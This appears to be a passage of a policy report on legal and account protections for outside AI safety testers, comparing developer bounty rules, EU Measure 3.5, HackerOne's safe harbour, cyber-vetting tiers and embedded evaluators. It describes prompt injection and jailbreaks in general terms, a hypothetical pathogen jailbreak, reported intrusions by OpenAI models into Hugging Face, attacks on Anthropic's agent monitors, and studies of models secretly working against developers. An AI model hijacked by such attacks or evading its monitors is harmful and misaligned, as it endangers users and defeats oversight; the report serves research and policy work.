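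For accounts, they therefore suggested that universities, government bodies or non-profit groups could approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would have its own access keys and answer for any misuse of them. A company unwilling to share that power could instead run a transparent appeals process, ideally with independent reviewers. But requiring approval by a university makes access depend on status again. An amateur would have to find a sponsor, and a sponsor that answers for misuse has good reason to refuse someone it barely knows.

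OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", although the authors thought the scope was still unclear. Three of them then took the idea to American policymakers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but not yet AI safety research.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow now

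The proposal had changed little a year later. In its 2025 brief, Stanford HAI assessed seven top developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research.

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, excludes adversarial testing of its models. The bug bounty rules that Anthropic posted in May 2026 also exclude jailbreaks, and they give the company "final and sole discretion" over whether a tester is acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues had objected to that wording two years earlier.

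Anthropic asks people who find jailbreaks to email it enough detail for its staff to reproduce the problem. But its promise not to sue covers research that follows its bounty policy, which excludes jailbreaks, so the promise probably does not protect the sender. A cautious tester might therefore hesitate to send Anthropic proof that they had broken its rules.

Anthropic's bounty requires testers to register with a HackerOne email address and label their requests with their HackerOne username. This condition would be useful in any safe harbour because it lets the company see declared testing as it happens, without guessing at motives. An attacker could register too, but would leave a trail back to an account.

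Anthropic and OpenAI pay for some jailbreaks, on subjects they choose. Anthropic ran an invitation-only programme, then offered up to $15,000 for new "universal" jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as chemical and biological weapons. A universal jailbreak defeats safeguards across many questions. Participants attacked a safety system Anthropic had not yet released. The following year, in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, the company invited attacks on a newer version. OpenAI runs private campaigns on particular harms, including biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.

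OpenAI (2026) opened its public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March. The programme accepts some risks that are not traditional security flaws, in three areas:

- **Agents.** The main example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that someone else's AI agent reads. The attack must hijack the agent at least half the time. Testers can also report an agent that takes other harmful actions, if the harm is plausible and material.
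- **OpenAI's secrets.** This covers outputs that reveal proprietary information about how a model reasons, and other leaks of company information.
- **Accounts.** Testers can report ways to get round automation controls, manipulate signals of trust or evade bans.

The 50 per cent rule saves OpenAI's staff from investigating results they cannot reproduce, but it also excludes some serious attacks. An injection that works one time in five would still hijack about 200 of every 1,000 agents exposed to it.

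Jailbreaks are in scope only in the private campaigns. OpenAI may consider other flaws case by case if they could lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". In the announcement, OpenAI says what it will reward but makes no promise about lawsuits or account closures. Its usage policies still forbid "unsolicited safety testing", and it is unclear how this ban fits with the safe harbour OpenAI widened in 2024.

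Under the rule on accounts, testers may earn a reward for opening a second account to show that bans are easy to evade, yet they break the rules if they open one to finish a study of biased housing advice.

### Flaws shared by many models

In 2025 Longpre returned to the subject with a group that included experts in software security, law and policy. Their paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, as well as wider disclosure programmes with legal protection for testers. A prompt that works on one company's model often works on its competitors' models too. The paper also called for a shared system to pass each report to everyone whose models may have the flaw. HackerOne lists the paper among the recommendations it followed for its AI safe harbour.

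Ordinary disclosure deadlines work best when one vendor can fix the flaw. If five developers' systems have the same flaw, the finder has to manage five procedures, and the first publication exposes the other four companies' users. Waiting for the slowest company lets that company decide when everyone learns about the flaw.

It is also hard to say when a developer has fixed a jailbreak. A new filter may block the reported prompt but not a version with a few words changed. If one of the models has downloadable weights, its developer cannot recall the copies people already have, so those copies may never be fixed.

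Confidentiality rules make coordination harder. Anthropic asks testers to send a separate report to each company whose service has the flaw, and promises never to restrict reports about other companies' products. But testers may not tell a third party about the flaw in Anthropic's system until Anthropic has responded in writing. Read strictly, these rules let a tester warn a competitor about its model but not add that Claude has the same flaw. Each company could then treat a shared weakness as its own minor bug.

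A coordinating body could receive one report, send it to every developer on the same day and set a single publication date. Computer security already has organisations that do this for flaws in widely shared software. The main danger is a leak, which may have happened with Microsoft's early warnings about SharePoint. The coordinator could reduce that risk by first sending a description and the failure rate, then giving the working prompt only to engineers who need it.

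### Measure 3.5 of the EU code

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) contains an EU version of the safe-harbour promise that covers both lawsuits and account suspensions. Companies sign the voluntary code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, although following it is not conclusive proof. Its safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones.

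Measure 3.5, on monitoring after a model's release, requires the developer to give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version and, if available, its written reasoning. Evaluators must also get the version with the fewest safeguards, so they can see what an attacker could get if the safeguards failed. The developer may use the evaluators' results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and may not train models on their tests without permission.

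The developer also promises not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing or publishing. That wording would rule out closing their accounts as well as suing them. It does not clearly cover less visible punishments, such as leaving a critic out of the next round of testing.

#### The five conditions

Evaluators keep this protection as long as they meet five conditions, on availability, user data, public safety, threats and disclosure.

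Researchers must not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, for example by flooding the service with traffic, unless the developer has expressly allowed it. Researchers whose tests slow the service by accident should keep their protection.

They also must not intentionally access, change or use sensitive or confidential user data in breach of EU law. If they come across such data, they may collect only what is necessary, must not pass it on, and must delete it as soon as the law allows.

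The public safety condition forbids evaluators from intentionally using their access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety and security. This condition is the hardest to apply, because an evaluator may have to ask a model about pathogens to learn whether it can help make one. A sensible reading would let the evaluator ask the question and store the answer securely, but not carry out the instructions or give them to others, though the code does not make this distinction.

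Evaluators may not use their findings to threaten the developer, its users or other companies that build on the model. Disclosure "under pre-agreed policies and timelines" does not count as a threat. Evaluators may therefore keep to a fixed publication date, but may not offer to move it in return for money.

Finally, they must follow the developer's public disclosure procedure. The procedure may not let the developer delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is "exceptionally necessary". The code gives the example of findings whose publication would materially increase the systemic risk.

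Unlike the US Justice Department's definition, the conditions don't require research to be the evaluator's only purpose. An evaluator who dislikes the company or hopes to become famous has the same protection as anyone else. The first three conditions do require judging intent, but only whether the person meant to do a particular act, which logs and messages can often show.

The limit of 30 business days is about six weeks, less than half of Project Zero's 90 days. The period runs separately for each developer. If a company learns of a jailbreak on Monday 11 January 2027, it can normally delay publication until 22 February. A competitor that learns of it two weeks later has until 8 March. An evaluator who publishes on the earlier date may violate the second company's procedure, so telling every company on the same day is safer.

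The exception for dangerous findings could matter more than the limit. It has no maximum length, and Measure 3.5 does not name anyone to settle disputes about it. A developer could plausibly invoke it for almost any working jailbreak involving weapons. Evaluators can weaken the developer's case by publishing the failure rate without the prompt.

#### Who counts as an evaluator

An independent external evaluator can be a person or an organisation. The evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, and the developer must not control the evaluator's conclusions. A hobbyist could meet this definition more easily than a consultancy that gets most of its income from the developer.

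But developers choose which evaluators get access, using criteria they must publish. The ban on retaliation refers to "the independent external evaluators", which most naturally means the ones developers chose, so someone who tests a chatbot through an ordinary account, without applying, is probably not protected. A developer could also protect fewer people by choosing fewer evaluators, since the code does not define an "adequate number".

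Samwald and colleagues set stricter requirements for evaluators who test a model as part of the full risk assessment, for example before its release. These evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and proper information security. If a developer searches early and cannot find anyone suitable, it may go ahead without them but must allow for the extra uncertainty.

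#### The exemption for similarly safe models

A developer does not have to give evaluators this access if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model for the risk in question. The new model must not create a materially different risk scenario, and it must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The developer must also know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. A cheaper, slightly weaker version of an existing model might qualify, but a new model that is much better at hacking should not.

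The reference model must have gone through the code's full risk assessment or been on the market before the code was published. The developer must also know enough about how the model works and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. An older model that no outsider has examined could therefore serve as the standard. The developer makes the comparison itself but must justify it in its report to the AI Office. If the older model later loses its status as a reference, the developer has six months to find another or meet the full requirements.

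#### Signatories and enforcement

The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign still has to comply with the AI Act, but has made no promise under Measure 3.5.

The AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, the office can request information and access to models, require a developer to reduce risks, impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, and have a model withdrawn. It prefers to start with informal talks. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect.

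The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for developers to get their models under control and mentioned the power to recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered it new for the Commission to publicly link a recall to specific incidents. By October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was describing incidents at AI companies as the first test of the rules.

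There is no public sign that the AI Office has acted against a signatory for retaliating against an evaluator. That could mean signatories are keeping their promise, or that evaluators who depend on them for access do not want to complain. Evaluators would probably have to rely on the AI Office to enforce the promise, because the code does not give them a right to sue.

### HackerOne's AI safe harbour

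HackerOne (2026) launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January for companies that use its platform. A company that adopts it recognises good-faith AI research as authorised, refrains from legal action, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service, and supports researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorised work. The protection applies only to AI systems the company owns or controls. A tester who attacks a shop's chatbot may therefore have permission from the shop but not from the developer of the underlying model.

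HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research covers tests for unintended outputs and ways round safeguards, which older safe harbours leave out. The company's *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement*, written for ordinary security research, applies only to work on a "security flaw or vulnerability".

In its guidance for both versions, HackerOne tells companies not to judge good faith on their own or withdraw protection afterwards. If the two sides disagree, they should look to best practices and standards. This improves on Anthropic's "sole discretion", but the guidance does not name anyone to decide if the disagreement continues. There is also little settled practice for AI tests. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers disagreed about whether to warn companies before publishing and whether to release the prompts at all. The launch announcement also contains no promise about closed accounts.

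It is not clear who has adopted the AI safe harbour. Neither the announcement nor Johnson's report on the launch names an adopter. The announcement names Anthropic as a customer, but the field for the AI safe harbour is empty in the May 2026 record of Anthropic's bounty programme. Adopters can display a badge on their HackerOne page, and once they switch the protection on, only HackerOne's staff can switch it off.

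Even a Gold Standard badge would not settle how good faith is judged. An older Anthropic disclosure programme, now closed, had adopted the standard, according to its record, but its rules still gave the company "final and sole discretion" over good faith. That conflicts with HackerOne's guidance, and a researcher would have needed legal advice to work out which text applied.

### One disputed test under five sets of rules

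| Rules | Who can use them | Are jailbreaks covered? | Closed accounts | Who decides good faith | When the tester can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposal | Anyone who follows the rules | Yes | Company tries to avoid them and offers appeals | Not the company alone | After an agreed period, usually 90 days |
| Measure 3.5 | Evaluators, probably only those the developer chose | Yes, as part of an evaluation | Forbidden as retaliation | Not stated | After at most 30 business days, with exceptions |
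| HackerOne's AI safe harbour | Anyone testing the AI systems an adopter has listed | Yes | No promise in the announcement | Should not be the company alone | Depends on the adopter's programme |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Researchers who apply | Only in private campaigns | No promise in the announcement | Not stated in the announcement | Not stated in the announcement |
| Anthropic's bug bounty | Anyone outside US-sanctioned countries and not on a sanctions list | No | No promise | Anthropic | After Anthropic confirms in writing |

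Suppose a freelance researcher in Vienna finds a role-play prompt that gets three companies' chatbots to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. The researcher uses ordinary accounts, makes 400 attempts on each model, of which about 40 succeed, and keeps the answers in an encrypted file. They report the flaw to all three companies on the same day and say that in 45 days they will publish the failure rates and a general description of the method, but not the prompt. One company closes the researcher's account, objecting that a single answer would have proved the flaw and that the publication date is a threat.

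Under the 2024 proposal, the researcher could appeal, and the company could not decide the matter alone. The researcher's biggest problem would be publishing after 45 days, which would break the company's policy if it required the usual 90-day wait, even though the research itself was careful.

The date would be easier to defend under Measure 3.5, because 30 business days usually end after 42 calendar days. If the company had chosen the researcher as an evaluator, it would need to show that they had broken one of the conditions. Its best argument would be that even a general description could help someone make a weapon, which might justify a longer delay but not closing the account. But the researcher never applied, so they would probably have no protection.

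If the company had adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbour, the two sides would have to compare the researcher's test with best practice. The researcher would have a good chance of avoiding a lawsuit, but might not get the account back.

The two bounty programmes would help least. OpenAI would probably treat the report as out of scope unless the researcher had joined a private campaign on biological risks. Anthropic would want the report by email, but its promise not to sue probably would not apply.

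The company's complaint about the number of attempts is weak. One success proves that a jailbreak can work, but not how often. With 40 successes in 400 attempts, the true rate is probably between 7 and 13 per cent, whereas with two successes in 20 it could be anywhere from about 1 to 32 per cent. Anthropic's rule limits testers to what is "minimally required" to prove a flaw, which suits a broken website better than a model that fails some of the time. But the researcher could have deleted most of the answers after scoring them, and a good safe harbour for AI would require that.

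### Developers' objections

Developers have said little in public about these proposals. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond when Johnson asked them for comment, so some of their objections have to be inferred from the rules they write.

The most serious objection is that attackers will claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour protects only people who can show afterwards that they followed the rules, so an attacker gains nothing by claiming it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes similar protection for auditors and researchers, also rejects blanket immunity and would allow a decision after an incident.

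Judging good faith after the fact works well for lawsuits but less well for accounts. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon will have them before any review begins, and won't care about losing protection later. A company therefore needs to be able to suspend a suspicious account at once. It can still owe the user a reason, a quick appeal and, if the research was honest, a restored account. Longpre and colleagues accept review after a suspension, but an appeal that takes months is little better than a ban for a researcher in the middle of a study.

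Developers can also object that jailbreaks are too numerous to fix one by one, a concern reflected in OpenAI's preference for flaws with "discrete remediation steps". That is a fair reason not to pay for every jailbreak, but it does little to justify punishing the people who report them. Bounty programmes usually fail to separate payment from protection, because their safe harbours cover only the flaws the company wants reported. A company could refuse to pay for a jailbreak and still promise not to close the finder's account.

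Publishing a working prompt is also risky, since attackers can use it immediately. Researchers can reduce that risk by delaying publication or withholding the prompt. But Longpre and colleagues warn that when researchers share findings only with people they know, others cannot reproduce the work and the public learns about the most sensitive flaws late.

Checking researchers takes staff time, which may be why some applicants to access programmes never get a reply. Sharing the checks with universities would help, as would rules that need no application. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that developers post testing permissions and a promise not to retaliate on their websites, without waiting for a law. Such a general permission could protect the freelancer in Vienna, but a developer would still want to know who they were before giving them the version with the fewest safeguards.

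## How AI companies vet people who want fewer restrictions

Anthropic and OpenAI both relax some of their models' safeguards for people who can show who they are and what they need the model for. The companies built these schemes for computer security, where defenders and attackers need much of the same help. Researchers who want to find out whether the model itself is dangerous get almost nothing from either scheme. The companies choose a few outside organisations for that work, and staff from some of them have worked inside the companies' offices since October 2026.

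### Judging the person as well as the request

Most safeguards are based on what someone types, so they cannot distinguish a tester hired by a bank from a thief who wants to rob it. Both may ask for an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw.

Vetting can reduce the proportion of criminals among the people a company approves. If 1,000 people want working exploits and 20 of them are criminals, one requester in 50 is dangerous. A check that stops 18 of the criminals and also turns away 196 of the 980 honest people would approve 786 people, of whom two are criminals, or about one in 400. The company could then answer requests that it would be reckless to answer for everyone.

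Those figures understate the risk of vetting, because the two criminals who got through now have a more helpful model than any of the 20 had before. A check that is good enough for mildly risky help may be too weak for the most dangerous help, so both companies ask for more evidence as they remove more restrictions.

Attackers have already posed as authorised testers to get help from AI models, so an unsupported claim of permission is weak evidence. Even good evidence does not rule out misuse. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access*, its application form for organisations, that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". OpenAI and Anthropic both keep other safeguards running after they approve someone.

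### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic used to offer security professionals one level of extra access. It now offers three, according to its help page *Cyber Verification Program*, updated on 6 October 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks |
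| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Individuals can get only Defense Access. They need a paid account, a passport or other government photo ID, and a phone in case Anthropic asks for a live selfie. They must also describe their security work and accept the programme's terms. Applicants do not need an employer, a certificate or a list of past findings, so a self-taught bug hunter can apply on the same terms as a professor.

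A passport shows who an applicant is but not what they plan to do. Knowing their identity still lets Anthropic hold a real person responsible later, and probably makes it harder for someone it removes to return under a new email address. The applicant's description of their work matters too. In a September email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic told an applicant that it had adjusted the safeguards to allow "the cyber use cases you described".

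For Red Team Access, Anthropic wants a track record. A security firm must show one of four things in its own name:

- a recent credit for finding a flaw in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws
- authority to assign numbers in that catalogue
- full membership of FIRST, an international forum of security response teams
- an accreditation for security testing

A smaller firm with none of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent client reference or redacted report. A company's own red team must name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

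These rules are hard for a freelance penetration tester to meet, because a one-person company cannot supply two certified testers. The company could still qualify if the catalogue credits it with finding a recent flaw, though Anthropic warns that matching a listed requirement does not guarantee approval. Even if approved, the freelancer would need a separate approval before using Claude on clients' systems.

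A CVE credit is better evidence of good faith than a certificate, because it usually means that someone reported a flaw instead of quietly using it. A certificate shows skill, and a skilled criminal can pass the exam. Even a CVE credit doesn't show whether the person kept other flaws secret. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check for itself, such as an entry in a public registry, and usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot.

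Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. Applicants must show that they have authority to test such systems and explain what Red Team Access prevents them from doing.

Organisations must also vouch for their own security. For the two higher tiers, this includes background checks and company-controlled devices. Anthropic can enforce some of these conditions through account settings. For example, a workspace with the wrong settings stays inactive. An organisation on the developer platform that exceeds its user limit loses access in every workspace until it is back under the limit.

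Most approved users have to let Anthropic store their data so that it can look for misuse, and its staff review the requests that its automated systems flag. This lets the company judge how users behave as well as who they are. But organisations already exempt from data storage for Anthropic's most powerful models can keep that exemption for internal work, so Anthropic has less to check afterwards.

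Anthropic forbids some uses in every tier, including extortion, attacks that knock a service offline, and any request "with stated malicious intent". That last rule only catches attackers who state their intent. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can try again after seven days, but Anthropic describes no appeal to anyone outside the company.

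### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's scheme began in 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber. In June, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* still used that name for the rules governing Daybreak, its range of security products. The company now calls the access itself Daybreak, with tiers called Daybreak Blue, for defensive work such as malware analysis, and Daybreak Red, for advanced security assessments. According to OpenAI, individuals must be at least 18 and can apply only for Blue, although a few may have Red as an exception.

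An individual with only Blue does not get fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's newest models, whereas Anthropic adjusts the safeguards on its powerful Mythos models even in the lowest of its three tiers.

When OpenAI decides what to allow, it considers the applicant's identity, intended use and risk, as well as their "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion favours someone who maintains widely used software over a hobbyist. It is sensible to weigh the good an applicant could do against the risk, but this does not establish whether the applicant is honest.

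Individuals prove their identity through Persona, an outside verification company. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes a government ID check, further identity checks like those banks run on new customers, and signals such as the state of the person's device.

They also need a physical security key, a small device that they plug into a computer or tap against a phone to sign in. A login stored on the phone does not count. Biometric Update reported that the rule would start on 1 September 2026, but OpenAI's current instructions give existing individual users until 1 October. The ID check connects an account to a person, and the key makes it harder for anyone else to use that account.

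Organisations go through a separate process with stricter legal terms. In the August 2026 version, OpenAI required them to guarantee that their answers were "true and correct in all respects" and to report any material change. A false answer was a serious breach of contract even if it was an honest mistake. The employee who submitted the form promised only that the answers were correct to the best of their knowledge after reasonable inquiry.

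The organisation also agreed to indemnify OpenAI. If someone broke the terms using its approved accounts and a third party brought a claim, the organisation would cover OpenAI's damages and legal costs, without the usual limit on its liability. The clause applied to "any use" that broke the terms, so it could include use by someone who had stolen an employee's login. OpenAI could suspend access without a refund whenever it thought this necessary. OpenAI has since renamed the form and may have changed the terms.

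Under these clauses, OpenAI would not have to prove that a customer meant to deceive it. But the indemnity might discourage a small security firm from applying, while a criminal using a false identity has little reason to fear a bill they never plan to pay.

### Honest users who lose access

In 2026 OpenAI corrected a fault in its Blue verification process and removed access from the individual accounts affected. OpenAI called this "our error", apologised, and invited people to apply again, but did not guarantee approval. It did not say in the apology how many accounts were affected.

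Users described the effects on OpenAI's forum. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one wrote that their approved access had worked until 18 August and disappeared the next day. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, another reported losing access a day after getting it and then failing a second identity check. Only the users' side of these cases is public. The fault may have let through people OpenAI should have stopped. If so, checking everyone again was a reasonable precaution, though it interrupted the work of people who had done what OpenAI asked.

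OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain which check the person failed. Withholding the reason makes it harder for attackers to learn how to pass, but it also prevents an honest applicant from correcting a mistake. For instance, someone whose name appears differently on two documents might never find out that the mismatch caused the failure.

People can also lose Blue access for reasons that aren't suspicious, such as switching off a security setting or moving to a plan that doesn't qualify. They keep their ChatGPT account and old conversations, so the penalty is milder than the bans Midjourney imposed on the artist studying its image generator. But someone responding to a break-in could start getting the usual refusals again when they urgently need help.

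Even approved users may be refused. Anthropic warns that its filters may block permitted security work, and OpenAI may block a request if its systems classify the purpose as too ambiguous.

In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked researchers who were using Claude for possible bioweapon research, Tom's Guide reported. Legitimate biologists stopped by the same safeguards cannot get them lifted through the Cyber Verification Program, because approval changes only the computer security safeguards. Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards in place in every tier.

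### Stolen logins and resold access

Someone the company never vetted can still use an approved person's account. An approved login is also worth more to a thief than an ordinary one. Axios' *OpenAI gives users option to ditch passwords* (2026) reported that allegedly stolen credentials for 20 million ChatGPT accounts were circulating online, though OpenAI may not have approved any of those users for extra access.

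Replacing passwords often limits the damage if one is stolen. Anthropic makes Defense Access users replace their API keys, the passwords that software uses to reach a model, at least every seven days. From 15 December it will stop accepting API keys from these users altogether. Red Team and Specialized users on its developer platform already have to turn these keys off. OpenAI's physical keys protect individual accounts against stolen passwords. Axios reported a discounted price of $68 for a pair, although people may use other compatible keys.

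None of this stops an approved person from lending or selling access. OpenAI forbids customers from reselling Daybreak access or using it in products for outsiders. Otherwise, one approved company could give thousands of unvetted people access to a less restricted model.

Anthropic lets approved firms do some work for outside customers, but those customers cannot use the model directly. In a "managed service", the firm's own staff use Claude, review the results and send the customer only the finished work. A firm can also apply to sell a defensive product whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic is not yet accepting applications for products that let customers type their own prompts. A firm that serves customers without approval can lose its place in the programme.

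Anthropic can check some of these conduct rules against its records. If an approved team of ten suddenly sends requests around the clock about hundreds of unrelated companies, it may be reselling access, or it may have won a large contract. Anthropic would need to ask before drawing a conclusion.

### Applicants from the wrong country

OpenAI says it cannot approve people for Daybreak in some regions under its current identity and eligibility rules. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the standard for physical keys, carried a report in 2026 that OpenAI was also tightening restrictions on "high-risk entities and jurisdictions".

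An identity check can confuse where someone lives with which passport they hold. For a separate check on developers, OpenAI accepts only IDs from countries on its list, so an engineer who lives in a listed country but holds a passport from an unlisted one could fail. In the forum thread *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, an applicant apparently in Saudi Arabia described about ten failed attempts with an ID card and passport. Saudi Arabia was on OpenAI's list of countries for ordinary developer access, and the thread doesn't show whether nationality, a technical fault or something else caused the failures.

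Anthropic also uses Persona to check identities. Someone whose documents Persona cannot verify may therefore have trouble with both companies.

One argument for excluding some countries is that an ID check is weak against a hostile government, which can issue genuine passports to its own agents. Microsoft had a related reason for restricting early warnings for companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the state. But a rule based on country also excludes honest security staff at hospitals and banks there, who face the same attackers as everyone else and often have fewer resources.

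Nationality may be an issue for applicants to Anthropic's highest tier, even those from countries friendly to the US. A European company that tests power grids would have to accept the US government's involvement in its application, and the application could include sensitive details about which systems it tests and how.

### Vetting for AI safety research

Neither security scheme offers a tier for testing the AI model itself. Anthropic's usage policy still applies in full to everyone the company approves. OpenAI allows people to test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and Daybreak approval does not include permission to attack ChatGPT.

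The freelance researcher in Vienna, who found a jailbreak that produced instructions for growing a pathogen, could apply for Defense Access by submitting a passport and a description of some security work. If Anthropic approved the application, Claude would be more willing to analyse malware. But the biology safeguards would not change, and the approval would not excuse the researcher's 400 jailbreak attempts.

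This gap exists partly because permission comes from different parties. When a bank hires someone to test its network, the bank authorises the test and the AI company only needs evidence that it did. When the target is the AI model, the AI company decides whether to authorise a test whose results may embarrass it. Publicly funded researchers have the same difficulty with social media platforms, so the EU gave regulators the final decision on who may see the platforms' internal data.

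AI companies have mostly dealt with this by choosing testers themselves. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. The GPT-5 tests covered risks including deception, hacking and the ability to carry out long tasks alone. Companies also choose the evaluators under Measure 3.5 of the EU code.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works temporarily inside an AI company but belongs to another organisation. The idea gained support after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In September, Anthropic promised stronger outside assessment, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

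Anthropic started first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had begun work. Anthropic wants evaluators who know how to test advanced models and how such tests can mislead. It also wants them to be independent, which means they own no shares in the company they evaluate and don't depend on it financially or operationally. SecureBio and Accenture also work with Anthropic as evaluators, with less access and more limited rights to publish, and the company was in early talks with Hugging Face.

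The six members of the METR team use Anthropic's equipment, offices and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). People with this kind of access can find flaws that an outsider would miss. In an earlier exercise, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

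*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions. Anthropic can still require METR to remove some information. Within three weeks, on 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions.

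Anthropic said the missing details could help other AI developers move faster. That concern is reasonable and not only commercial, since faster competitors could also mean less time for safety work. But readers who doubt METR's conclusions cannot check the evidence, and have to trust both METR's judgement and Anthropic's reasons for the redactions.

METR could still disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, so readers can see how much of the argument they have to take on trust.

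OpenAI announced its own scheme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations and gave each a different job:

- **Apollo Research** is looking at whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** will look for harmful or unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results.
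- **Transluce** is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.
- **Goodfire** is studying what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

These projects are short. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project.

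The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. According to Apollo's statement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge.

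A stricter rule applies to conversations with OpenAI's staff. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from a report based on one employee's misunderstanding, but it could also keep a candid remark about a hidden problem from the public. Apollo is still allowed to say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

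Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An employee who wants to report a danger discreetly would therefore do better to use a whistleblowing channel.

Critics thought these arrangements fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages, where an evaluator might learn what worries staff share with each other. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expected to deepen its relationships with the organisations, and that assessors can ask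 to speak to other employees.

Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, praised the choice of organisations but agreed that the scheme did not meet Altman's commitment. He was less sure about Goodfire's role, which he thought looked like contract work for OpenAI. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Turning down that much money is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire has a reason to stay on good terms with a company that might still want to buy it.

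Other evaluators have a milder version of the same problem, because the AI company decides whether to invite them back. An assessor who publishes a harsh report after a six-week pilot might not get a second project. OpenAI's rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods can deal with shares and job offers. They are less likely to stop an evaluator from softening a conclusion to keep its access, since the published report would look much like an honest one.

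## Britain's authorised testers for illegal imagery

Testing whether an image generator can produce child sexual abuse material may create that material if the safeguards fail. Making it is a serious offence in Britain, even if the image is computer-generated. An AI company can relax its own rules for a tester it trusts, but it can't exempt them from the law. In 2026 Parliament approved a technology testing defence for people whom the government authorises in advance. The power to set up the defence is in force, but there is no public sign that ministers have authorised anyone.

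### When a successful test breaks the law

The UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) confirms that creating, possessing or distributing abuse imagery is already illegal, including when AI generates it. A developer that tests its own model could therefore commit an offence if the model produces such imagery, whereas a researcher whose jailbreak produces malware can usually keep the output as evidence.

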